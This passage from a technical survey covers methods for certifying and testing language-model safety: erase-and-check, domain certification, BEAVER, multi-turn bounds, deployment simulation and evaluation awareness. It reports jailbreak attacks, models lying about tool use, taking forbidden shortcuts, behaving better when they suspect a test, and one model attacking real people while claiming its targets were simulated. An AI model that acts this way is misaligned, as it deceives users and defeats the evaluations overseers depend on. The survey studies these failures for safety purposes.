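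The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the 21 versions is $P$ itself. So if the filter flags $P$, the procedure flags $P + \alpha$, whatever $\alpha$ is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ such strings, and 21 checks cover all of them.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, protecting against one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt takes about 1,800 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt, the procedure has to try all of the roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$ ways of removing up to 20 of the 100. With a small, fast classifier as the filter, Kumar and colleagues needed at most 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

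The procedure can't detect a harmful request that the filter misses, so Kumar and colleagues get their certified detection rate by testing the filter on unmodified harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92% of 520 such requests. The small classifier, which they had trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test. That perfect score is limited evidence, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a true miss rate of 2.5%, and the training examples came from the same list as the test requests. The guarantee doesn't cover requests reworded until the filter misses them, or requests with 21 or more added tokens.

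Each extra version the procedure checks is another chance for a false alarm. When guarding against attacks at the end of the prompt, it accepted about 97% of harmless prompts with one filter and 98% with the other. Even at the 98% rate, it would turn away 200,000 of the shop's customer conversations a year.

A variant that uses less compute checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and has no certificate. It caught more than 90% of attacks generated by an automated search against the classifier. The sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from versions that were close to it but not identical.

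For the shop, the procedure's main weakness is that it checks the customer's message, not the assistant's reply. It could help block a request for a forged receipt. But when a customer asks whether they can return a broken kettle, the message is harmless and the assistant may still mislead them.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) certify replies instead, and their bound covers all possible prompts. They aim to stop an assistant from straying off its subject, as when an attacker tricks a health chatbot into explaining tax fraud.

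Their method, VALID, uses a second, much smaller model called the guide. They train the guide from scratch on text about the permitted subject and nothing else. It never sees the user's prompt. It only estimates how probable a given reply is as a piece of text on that subject. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $G(y)$ the guide's probability for $y$, and $N$ the number of tokens in $y$. The scaffold works as follows:

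1. The main model samples a reply $y$.
2. If $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, the scaffold sends the reply. The developer chooses $k$.
3. Otherwise the main model tries again. After $T$ failed attempts the scaffold declines to answer.

On any one attempt, the chance that the main model produces a particular reply $y$ is $L(y \mid x)$, and the scaffold sends $y$ only if that chance is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. With up to $T$ attempts, the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the user receives $y$ therefore satisfies

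$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the probability of $y$ above this limit. The limit therefore holds for the disguised questions that Lei and colleagues used against narrow assistants.

For example, with $k = 5$, a single attempt and a 20-token reply, the limit depends on the guide as follows. If the reply is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is $(32/1000)^{20}$, or about $10^{-30}$. If the reply is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one in twenty, the limit is $(32/20)^{20}$, which is far above 1 and so restricts nothing.

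Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. When they set $k$ so that the scaffold rejected 10% of good medical answers, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic answers in their test. Requiring a limit of at most $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic answer in the test set meant rejecting 15% of good answers. On a medical benchmark, that requirement lowered the score from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of $10^{-10}$ lowered it to 47.7%.

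The limit applies to each reply separately, and there are many off-topic replies. Adding up the limits for all 20-token off-topic replies gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times the guide's total probability for them. The resulting bound is useful only if that total probability is well below $10^{-30}$. Emde and colleagues accept that they can't compute the total, so they certify the worst case in a finite sample of off-topic replies instead.

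This makes one of the paper's examples easy to misread. For a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply from the sample per year, the paper suggests a limit of about $10^{-9}$. Over a year's 315 million requests, that limit allows each reply in the sample to appear about 0.3 times on average. If the sample contained 1,000 replies, together they could appear about 300 times a year.

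The guide also scores a reply without the prompt, so it can't distinguish a reply that fits the question from one that doesn't. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible reply from a tax adviser to a question about tax returns, but not to one about how often to shower. The guide is also likely to give similar probabilities to sentences with opposite meanings. A guide trained on the shop's correspondence would give "We can only offer store credit" a high probability, so VALID could keep the refund assistant from writing essays or code but would not help ensure property B, that it never misleads a customer about their rights.

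### Adding up the possible replies

*BEAVER* examines a model's possible replies to a single prompt by arranging them in a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds a token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of the reply so far. One pass through the model at any node gives the probabilities of all the branches from that node. A checking program, called the oracle, decides whether a complete reply has the property.

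At every stage, the replies fall into three groups: those confirmed to have the property, those confirmed to lack it, and those still unresolved. Let their total probabilities be $c$, $v$ and $w$, which add up to 1. The probability $P$ of a reply with the property then satisfies

$$c \le P \le c + w = 1 - v$$

The verifier computes the lower bound by counting every unresolved reply as bad, and the upper bound by counting every one as good. Both bounds are certain rather than statistical, and they are valid whenever the verifier stops.

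*BEAVER* illustrates this with a toy model asked for a command to list files. A reply is unsafe if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, or `chmod`, which changes who may use them. In the first pass, the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05, with the rest shared among other options. A reply that starts with `rm` or `chmod` is unsafe however it continues, so the verifier can rule out 0.17, and $P$ lies between 0 and 0.83. The second pass explores `ls`. The reply is just `ls` with probability 0.18, and this is safe, which raises the lower bound to 0.18. After three more passes, on the most probable unfinished replies, the lower bound reaches 0.58.

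BEAVER always explores the most probable unresolved point next. A longer text can't be more probable than its beginning, so this order resolves everything above a chosen probability $\epsilon$ in the fewest possible passes.

The method works well when replies are short and predictable. If the refund assistant only had to choose a reason for a return from three one-token labels, a single pass would give the exact probability of each choice for that customer's message. Free text is much harder. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no search could add up enough of these replies to show that the total is nearly 1. Showing that a model is unsafe is easier, because one bad opening can make every reply that starts with it unsafe, and those replies can be counted together.

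### Five open models under pressure

*BEAVER* tests five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks: revealing a real person's email address, writing insecure code, and continuing a sentence in a toxic way. Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial context, a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. For each task, the researchers drew 300 prompts at random from several thousand. They called a prompt risky if the verifier proved that the model's probability of giving a bad reply was more than 10%.

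The prompts were a random sample, so a Clopper-Pearson interval, which Lumos also uses, extends the result to the whole distribution. The table gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of adversarial contexts that are risky.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
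| Qwen3-30B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

The figure of at least 42% holds only for email addresses, although the paper's introduction gives it for all tasks and models. The distributions are also narrower than their size suggests. All the contexts for email addresses were variations on one template, with extra instructions inserted at random, so the result may not hold against an attacker who writes something different.

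BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The sampling method also had to be certain, so it could count each distinct reply only once. Using ordinary confidence intervals instead would have narrowed the gap. If 12 of 40 sampled replies are bad, a 95% interval for the rate of bad replies starts at about 17%, which is high enough to call the prompt risky. Sampling 40 replies of at most 32 tokens fits within the budget of 2,500 passes. BEAVER's main advantage is that its result for each prompt is certain and the same every time.

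A prompt counted as safe if bad replies had a total probability of at most 10%. Even with this loose threshold, the verifier certified only 19 to 59 of the 300 code prompts, depending on the model. To certify a failure rate of one in a million, it would have to reduce the unresolved probability to below one in a million. With Qwen3-4B, that probability was still 15% for code after an average of 6,126 passes per prompt and 18% for toxicity after 4,068, even though replies were capped at 32 tokens. Each tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ multiplied the number of passes by five to seven.

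Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but only for harmful replies, using a pattern in the model's internal activations as a guide. If the pattern is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound remains valid because the harmful replies found can't have a higher total probability than all harmful replies. A lower bound like this can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. BEAVER's developers wrote their own version of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 code prompts for Qwen3-4B. Their version certified 12 prompts as risky, and BEAVER certified 19.

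The researchers also applied BEAVER to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contained a draft of code that passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the line where the insecure code belonged, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

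### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, an attacker gets several attempts and can base each one on the replies so far. If each turn stays safe with probability at least $p$, whatever a permitted attacker writes, then all $k$ turns stay safe with probability at least $p^k$. At $p = 0.95$, this bound is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this by sorting conversations into clusters and bounding the risk within and between them. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they report that at least 55% of attacked conversations stay safe for five turns and at least 32% for ten. For Llama 2 7B, the lower bound falls to 2% after twenty turns. They assume the attacker can change each message by at most five characters.

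These numbers fall short of being certified. A certificate has to cover the worst permitted message in every possible state of the conversation, but Liu and colleagues estimate the worst case from about 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 samples were safe, the rule of three would give $p = 0.97$, which means only a 54% chance ($0.97^{20}$) of staying safe for 20 turns. Another of their improvements replaces $p$ with $\beta$, the chance that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory, when $\beta$ is larger. By their definitions, $\beta$ can't be larger, because every turn that counts toward $\beta$ also counts toward $p$. Their estimates for Llama 2 still put $\beta$ (0.79) above $p$ (0.78), probably because of sampling error.

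*BEAVER* lists a 2025 method that uses sampling to certify how robustly an agent chooses its tools. A certificate for a complete run would also have to cover everything the tools might return, since each result becomes part of the next input. The shop doesn't need such a certificate for property A (no refund above $100 without approval), because `payOut` enforces that rule on every run.

### The certificates compared

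| Method | Holds for | Assumes | Models reached | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Every input within a range around one input | The network's weights are known | Exact methods had reached about 100,000 activations by 2019; looser ones go further | Whether the answer is right; sampled replies |
| Randomized smoothing | Every image within distance $R$ of one image | Enough noisy samples | Any size; shown on full ImageNet | Whether the answer is right; larger or different changes |
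| Erase-and-check | A harmful request plus up to $d$ added tokens | The filter flags the original request | Llama 2 as the filter; the assistant can be any size | Rewording; longer additions; the assistant's replies |
| Domain certification | Every prompt, for one reply at a time | The guide gives off-topic text a low probability | 8 billion parameters | The total for all off-topic replies; false statements on the right subject |
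| BEAVER | Every reply to one prompt, up to a maximum length | The oracle is right; access to token probabilities | 70 billion parameters | Other prompts, except through sampling; long replies |
| Multi-turn bounds | Small edits to each message in a conversation | Sampled estimates match the worst case | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attacks that work through meaning |

### Attacks outside the certified set

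The attacks that work best on chatbots are often written in ordinary sentences. Crescendo starts with an innocent request and escalates. Liu and colleagues cite a near-perfect success rate for it in fewer than ten turns, and success rates above 70% for human testers against deployed defences. None of these attackers has to stay within five characters of a reference message or add at most 20 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Crescendo did not push the share of safe conversations below the reported bound. That is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't rule out that a stronger attack might.

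Cullen and colleagues raise the same objection for images. An attacker can rotate a photograph instead of altering its pixels slightly, or make a change that is small by one measure of distance but large by the one in the certificate. An attacker who can see the certificates can also use them to tell where not to search. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that promising guaranteed robustness may lead users to neglect other defences.

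Their complaint is mostly about how people describe certificates, and a precise description would largely resolve it. A shop that used erase-and-check with Llama 2 could truthfully claim to detect 92% of the requests on a particular list, even after an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end. If it instead advertised a "certified safe" assistant, a customer with a broken kettle would reasonably expect correct advice about refunds, which the certificate doesn't cover.

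## When real use differs from the test

The shop's test of 3,000 conversations bounds the failure rate for one mix of customers, the test distribution $D$. After release, the assistant serves a different mix, the deployment distribution $D'$. This difference, called a distribution shift, can change the failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. Two bounds limit how large this change can be.

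### Two bounds

As before, let $p(u)$ be the chance of failure on input $u$. The failure rates in the test and in use are

$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_u D(u)\,p(u), \qquad R_{\text{use}} = \sum_u D'(u)\,p(u)$$

The total variation distance between the two mixes is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_u |D'(u) - D(u)|$$

This is the share of conversations we would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. Both mixes add up to 1, so the inputs that became more common gained exactly as much as the others lost, and that amount is TV. The failure rate rises most if the assistant fails on everything that moved in and on nothing that moved out. It falls most in the opposite case. Therefore

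$$|R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}}| \le \mathrm{TV}$$

For the other bound, let $w$ be the largest value of $D'(u)/D(u)$, the factor by which any input became more common. Every term $D'(u)\,p(u)$ is then at most $w\,D(u)\,p(u)$, and adding up the terms gives

$$R_{\text{use}} \le w\,R_{\text{test}}$$

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gives a learning theory bound based on the distance between two distributions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, extends that work with a bound that has an extra term for cases where the right answer to an input also changes. A new consumer law would have that effect on the shop, because a reply that was correct last month could now be misleading.

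### Angry customers

Suppose the assistant misleads customers in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 2% of long, angry ones. In the test, long, angry conversations made up 1% of the total. Then a delivery firm goes on strike and their share rises to 20%. The failure rates before and after are

$$0.99 \times 0.01\% + 0.01 \times 2\% \approx 0.03\%$$

$$0.80 \times 0.01\% + 0.20 \times 2\% \approx 0.41\%$$

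In 10 million conversations, the shop would mislead about 3,000 customers at the old rate and about 41,000 at the new rate, even though the assistant treats each kind of customer exactly as it did before.

If the conversations within each kind stay the same, TV is 19 percentage points, so the TV bound allows a failure rate of 19%. The ratio bound is much tighter. Long, angry conversations became 20 times as common, so the failure rate can be at most 20 times 0.03%, or 0.6%. The TV bound is nearly always too loose for rare failures. To use it to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the shop would have to know that the two mixes differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

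The ratio bound fails when real use includes an input that never occurs in the test distribution, because $w$ is then infinite. The shop can count such inputs separately. If 0.5% of conversations concern an unforeseen product recall, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, even if the assistant fails in all of them. Adding this to the bound for the angry customers gives a total of about 1.1%.

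Most messages occur only once, so nobody can calculate either quantity over raw text. The shop has to sort conversations into kinds and assume that the failure rate within each kind stays the same. That assumption can be wrong too, because customers angry about a strike may ask different questions from customers angry about a kettle.

Testing each kind of conversation separately helps. At these failure rates, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 41% chance of containing no failures. Only about 30 of them would be long and angry, and even if all 30 passed, the failure rate for that kind could be almost 10%. If the shop tested 3,000 long, angry conversations, it would expect 60 failures. With a rate for each kind, it could calculate the overall rate for any mix of the two, including one it has not yet seen.

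Anyone who claims a failure rate therefore has to say what mix of use it applies to. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about self-driving cars. California has published how often companies' test vehicles had to disengage their automated driving. Readers who rank the companies by these figures are partly comparing roads, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. Crash counts without mileage are even harder to compare, since a company with more cars on the road has more opportunities for crashes.

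### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to keep the two mixes alike is to test on what users actually wrote. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
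2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tool results. The sample left out business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for them.

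The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any prompt, so the set predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 out of 10 and the prompts in 7 out of 10. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation looks better in all three comparisons, but the gap between 92% and 54% is based on very few cases.

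Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, presented made-up facts as true in 322 of 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than 4, so even a crude forecast would rank the two correctly.

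A harder test for the simulation is to predict better than the assumption that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that it would do so for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support this ($p = 0.66$). The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 comparisons. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

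The team also predicted that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts. It did ($p = 0.047$), but they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcome, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. Lastly, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 0.003%, and their audit found none. This finding assumes that the audit would notice anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. At the shop's volume, a failure just below that threshold could still affect almost 300 customers a year.

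### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a sharp fall when the rate in fact tripled. (An audit of a simulated release would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, so the method is better at finding this behaviour than at measuring it.)

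To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between these replies and the real ones must come from the environment, meaning the tools and software around the model. Any difference between these replies and GPT-5.4's replies in the old GPT-5.2 conversations must come from the inputs. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

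An agent's input $u$ includes the state of its tools, so a tester who copies the environment poorly creates a distribution shift. The shop could easily make this mistake by replaying last month's messages against today's order database, where the assistant would find that many of the customers had already received their refunds.

Agents pose a further difficulty because testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell the real ending of a run from a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when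 the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to chance. A weak judge would also score near chance, so the result is reassuring only if the judge is good at detecting simulations.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. A shop without its own logs could start with similar public data, though few WildChat conversations are about returning a product.

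Replaying conversations is still limited by sample size. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that the model can recognise

Matching the test's tasks to those in real use is not enough if something else in the input reveals that it is a test. Suppose every order number in the shop's test begins with "TEST", and no real one does. The two mixes then have no inputs in common, so TV is 1, $w$ is infinite, and neither bound limits the failure rate in use. An assistant that advised customers correctly when it saw the "TEST" prefix, and misled them otherwise, would pass every test. The prefix works like the backdoor triggers described earlier, except that it switches on good behaviour.

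Most evaluations contain clues of this kind. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations and for 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The same model wrote the replies in both cases, so the difference comes from the inputs, and the TV between test and real inputs is at least 93 percentage points. The bound based on TV is therefore useless for these evaluations. Simulated deployments were much harder to tell from real use. On this measure and two others, the rate at which they were identified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

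*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the clues that can reveal a test into those in the task and those in the environment. The researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise each task. Another model then simulated the user and the tools while the tested model did the same tasks. When shown one real and one simulated transcript, most models did no better than chance at identifying the evaluation. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

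The models did, however, reliably recognise as tests the tasks designed to check for sabotage, in which the model helped with safety research inside an AI company. They often did so because the situation was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task are less damaging than clues in the environment, because a model that met the same sensitive task in real use would suspect a test there too, and would presumably act the same way. For example, a customer who demands a false promise in writing looks suspicious both in the shop's test and in real life, but an order number beginning with "TEST" appears only in the test. The argument works if real tasks of that kind look like the simulated ones.

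Researchers tested four models and found no sabotage by any of them. But they accept that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and their tests would miss that.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test weakens the inference from test to real use only if it changes how the model behaves. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real work. All six did worse in the evaluations, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but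 describing the evaluation's purpose to it moved the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

In a small experiment, a newer model broke a rule less often when told it was being tested, which is the effect that most people worry about. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt explained that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The two studies may be compatible, because the line reveals what the test measures as well as the fact that it is a test.

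The post calls its findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of baited tasks. But it still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and its overall tendency to exploit weak grading seemed similar to Opus 5.5's. A developer who tested only with obvious bait would have seen a large improvement that ordinary users might not get.

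### What a model's remarks about testing show

Researchers often measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

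A remark of this kind shows that the possibility of a test came up, but not that the model believed it was being tested. Souly and colleagues often saw a model mention a possible test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if everything were real. Finding out whether the model would have acted differently without the suspicion requires a comparison such as peralice's.

The absence of remarks about being tested proves even less. Souly and colleagues recorded none from GPT-5, but they had no access to its full reasoning. Their simulated user could also rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model voiced suspicion, so counting remarks only in the final version would miss some. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything down. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, researchers who examined the internal workings of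 Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning.

Anthropic now checks directly whether a sense of being tested affects what its models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that an internal sense of being tested had shaped something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair because a reader needs both to correct the audit's results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

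A model's stated belief that it is in a test can also be a poor excuse for bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model claims to have recognised the test.

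Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose the shop's assistant suspects a test in 96% of the 3,000 conversations, and all 3,000 are clean. In the worst case, the assistant always behaves well when it is suspicious, so those 2,880 conversations are no evidence of how it treats customers when it isn't. Only the other 120 count, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. The 2.5% bound still assumes that those 120 resemble real conversations and that the assistant always writes its suspicions down.

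### Drift within a long conversation

A test may match the opening messages of real conversations and still miss problems that appear later. One mistake can make the next more likely, as happened in tests by Lei and colleagues. A five-message test script won't reveal a problem that starts at message thirty.

An average over all the turns of a conversation can hide such a decline. In Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), Beam, an open model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over turns and kinds of harm. In a four-turn conversation, that average would fit either a steady 88.9% or a fall from 98% to 94%, 86% and then 77.6%, a difference that matters to a user planning a long conversation.

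It also matters whether a rate is per reply or per conversation. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 0.2% of replies. If replies failed independently, about 4% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one lie. If failures tended to cluster in the same conversations, the share would be lower, but users in those conversations would be lied to more often.

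Deployment simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the new model's mistakes can't build on each other from one reply to the next. Available measurements suggest that this matters little in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues used conversations held with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4's rates changed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials. But the two models are closely related, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one run has far more opportunity to compound its mistakes.

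The shop can partly avoid the problem by adding a rule to the scaffold that passes every conversation to an employee after, say, 20 messages. It then needs a failure rate only for conversations up to that length, which it can test directly.

### Drift from week to week

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each kind of misbehaviour during a release. For the typical kind, the rate varied more within one release than it changed from that release to the next. A new model made the bigger difference only for the most changeable kinds. Users may not be the only cause, since OpenAI also updated its system prompts and other settings during those weeks.

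A test on one week's conversations may therefore give a poor estimate for another week. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from the whole previous release, and they now suspect that the most recent ones would have given better forecasts. A longer period does cover seasonal changes, though. For the shop, a test in October would miss the returns that arrive after Christmas, but a test on the whole year would include them only as a small share of the conversations.

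The shop can also keep checking after release. Suppose employees read 1,000 random conversations a week and raise an alarm if they find at least three misleading ones. At the old rate of 0.03%, they would raise a false alarm about once in five years. If the strike raised the rate to 0.41%, they would have a 77% chance of catching the increase in the first week. By the end of that week, the assistant would have misled nearly 800 customers. Methods like those Kotte tested, which adjust a threshold as errors come in, also need people to grade conversations in this way.

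Counting conversations by kind is much faster, because a program can check every conversation. With about 27,000 conversations a day, a rise in long, angry ones from 1% to 20% would be obvious within hours. If the shop has already measured the failure rate for that kind, it can calculate the new overall failure rate the same day and send angry customers to an employee. The count can't reveal a kind of conversation that nobody thought to define, so the shop still needs the weekly reading.

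## What a change of model, prompt or scaffold does to earlier results

A shop rarely keeps the same assistant for a year. The supplier retires the model, a manager adds a paragraph about gift cards to the system prompt, or a programmer adds a tool. Each change replaces the generator $G$ with a new generator $G'$, but the shop's 3,000 clean conversations were a test of $G$, not $G'$.

With verified software, a programmer knows what to check again after a change. CompCert's proof has a separate part for each compiler pass, so someone who rewrites one pass has to prove only that pass again. Property A (no refund above $100 without approval) is nearly as easy to recheck. The proof about `payOut` assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds after any change of model or prompt. If a programmer adds a tool, the shop has to check that the new tool can't move money or change the stored totals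 and limits, but doesn't have to recheck the other tools.

Nobody knows a comparable rule for property B (never misleading a customer about their rights). A general bound does exist. For each input $u$, let $d(u)$ be the total variation distance between the outputs of $G$ and $G'$. By the same argument as for two mixes of customers, the old and new failure rates satisfy

$$|R' - R| \le \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}[d(u)]$$

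Switching to a new model changes the wording of almost every reply, so $d(u)$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative, even if the new replies are just as accurate.

The bound becomes useful when a program limits which conversations the change can affect. Suppose the scaffold adds the paragraph about gift cards only to conversations that mention them, which make up 2% of the total. In the other 98%, the same model receives the same text as before, so $d(u) = 0$. The shop can then test gift-card conversations alone. If 300 of them have no failures, the failure rate among them is at most 1%, which adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. If the scaffold instead adds the paragraph to every conversation, it might also change the assistant's answers to unrelated questions, such as one about a broken kettle.

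### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a scaffold changes the safety scores of six models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. The third benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and the fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

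Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** lets the model reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, and reason again, up to five times.
- **Multi-agent** has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers.

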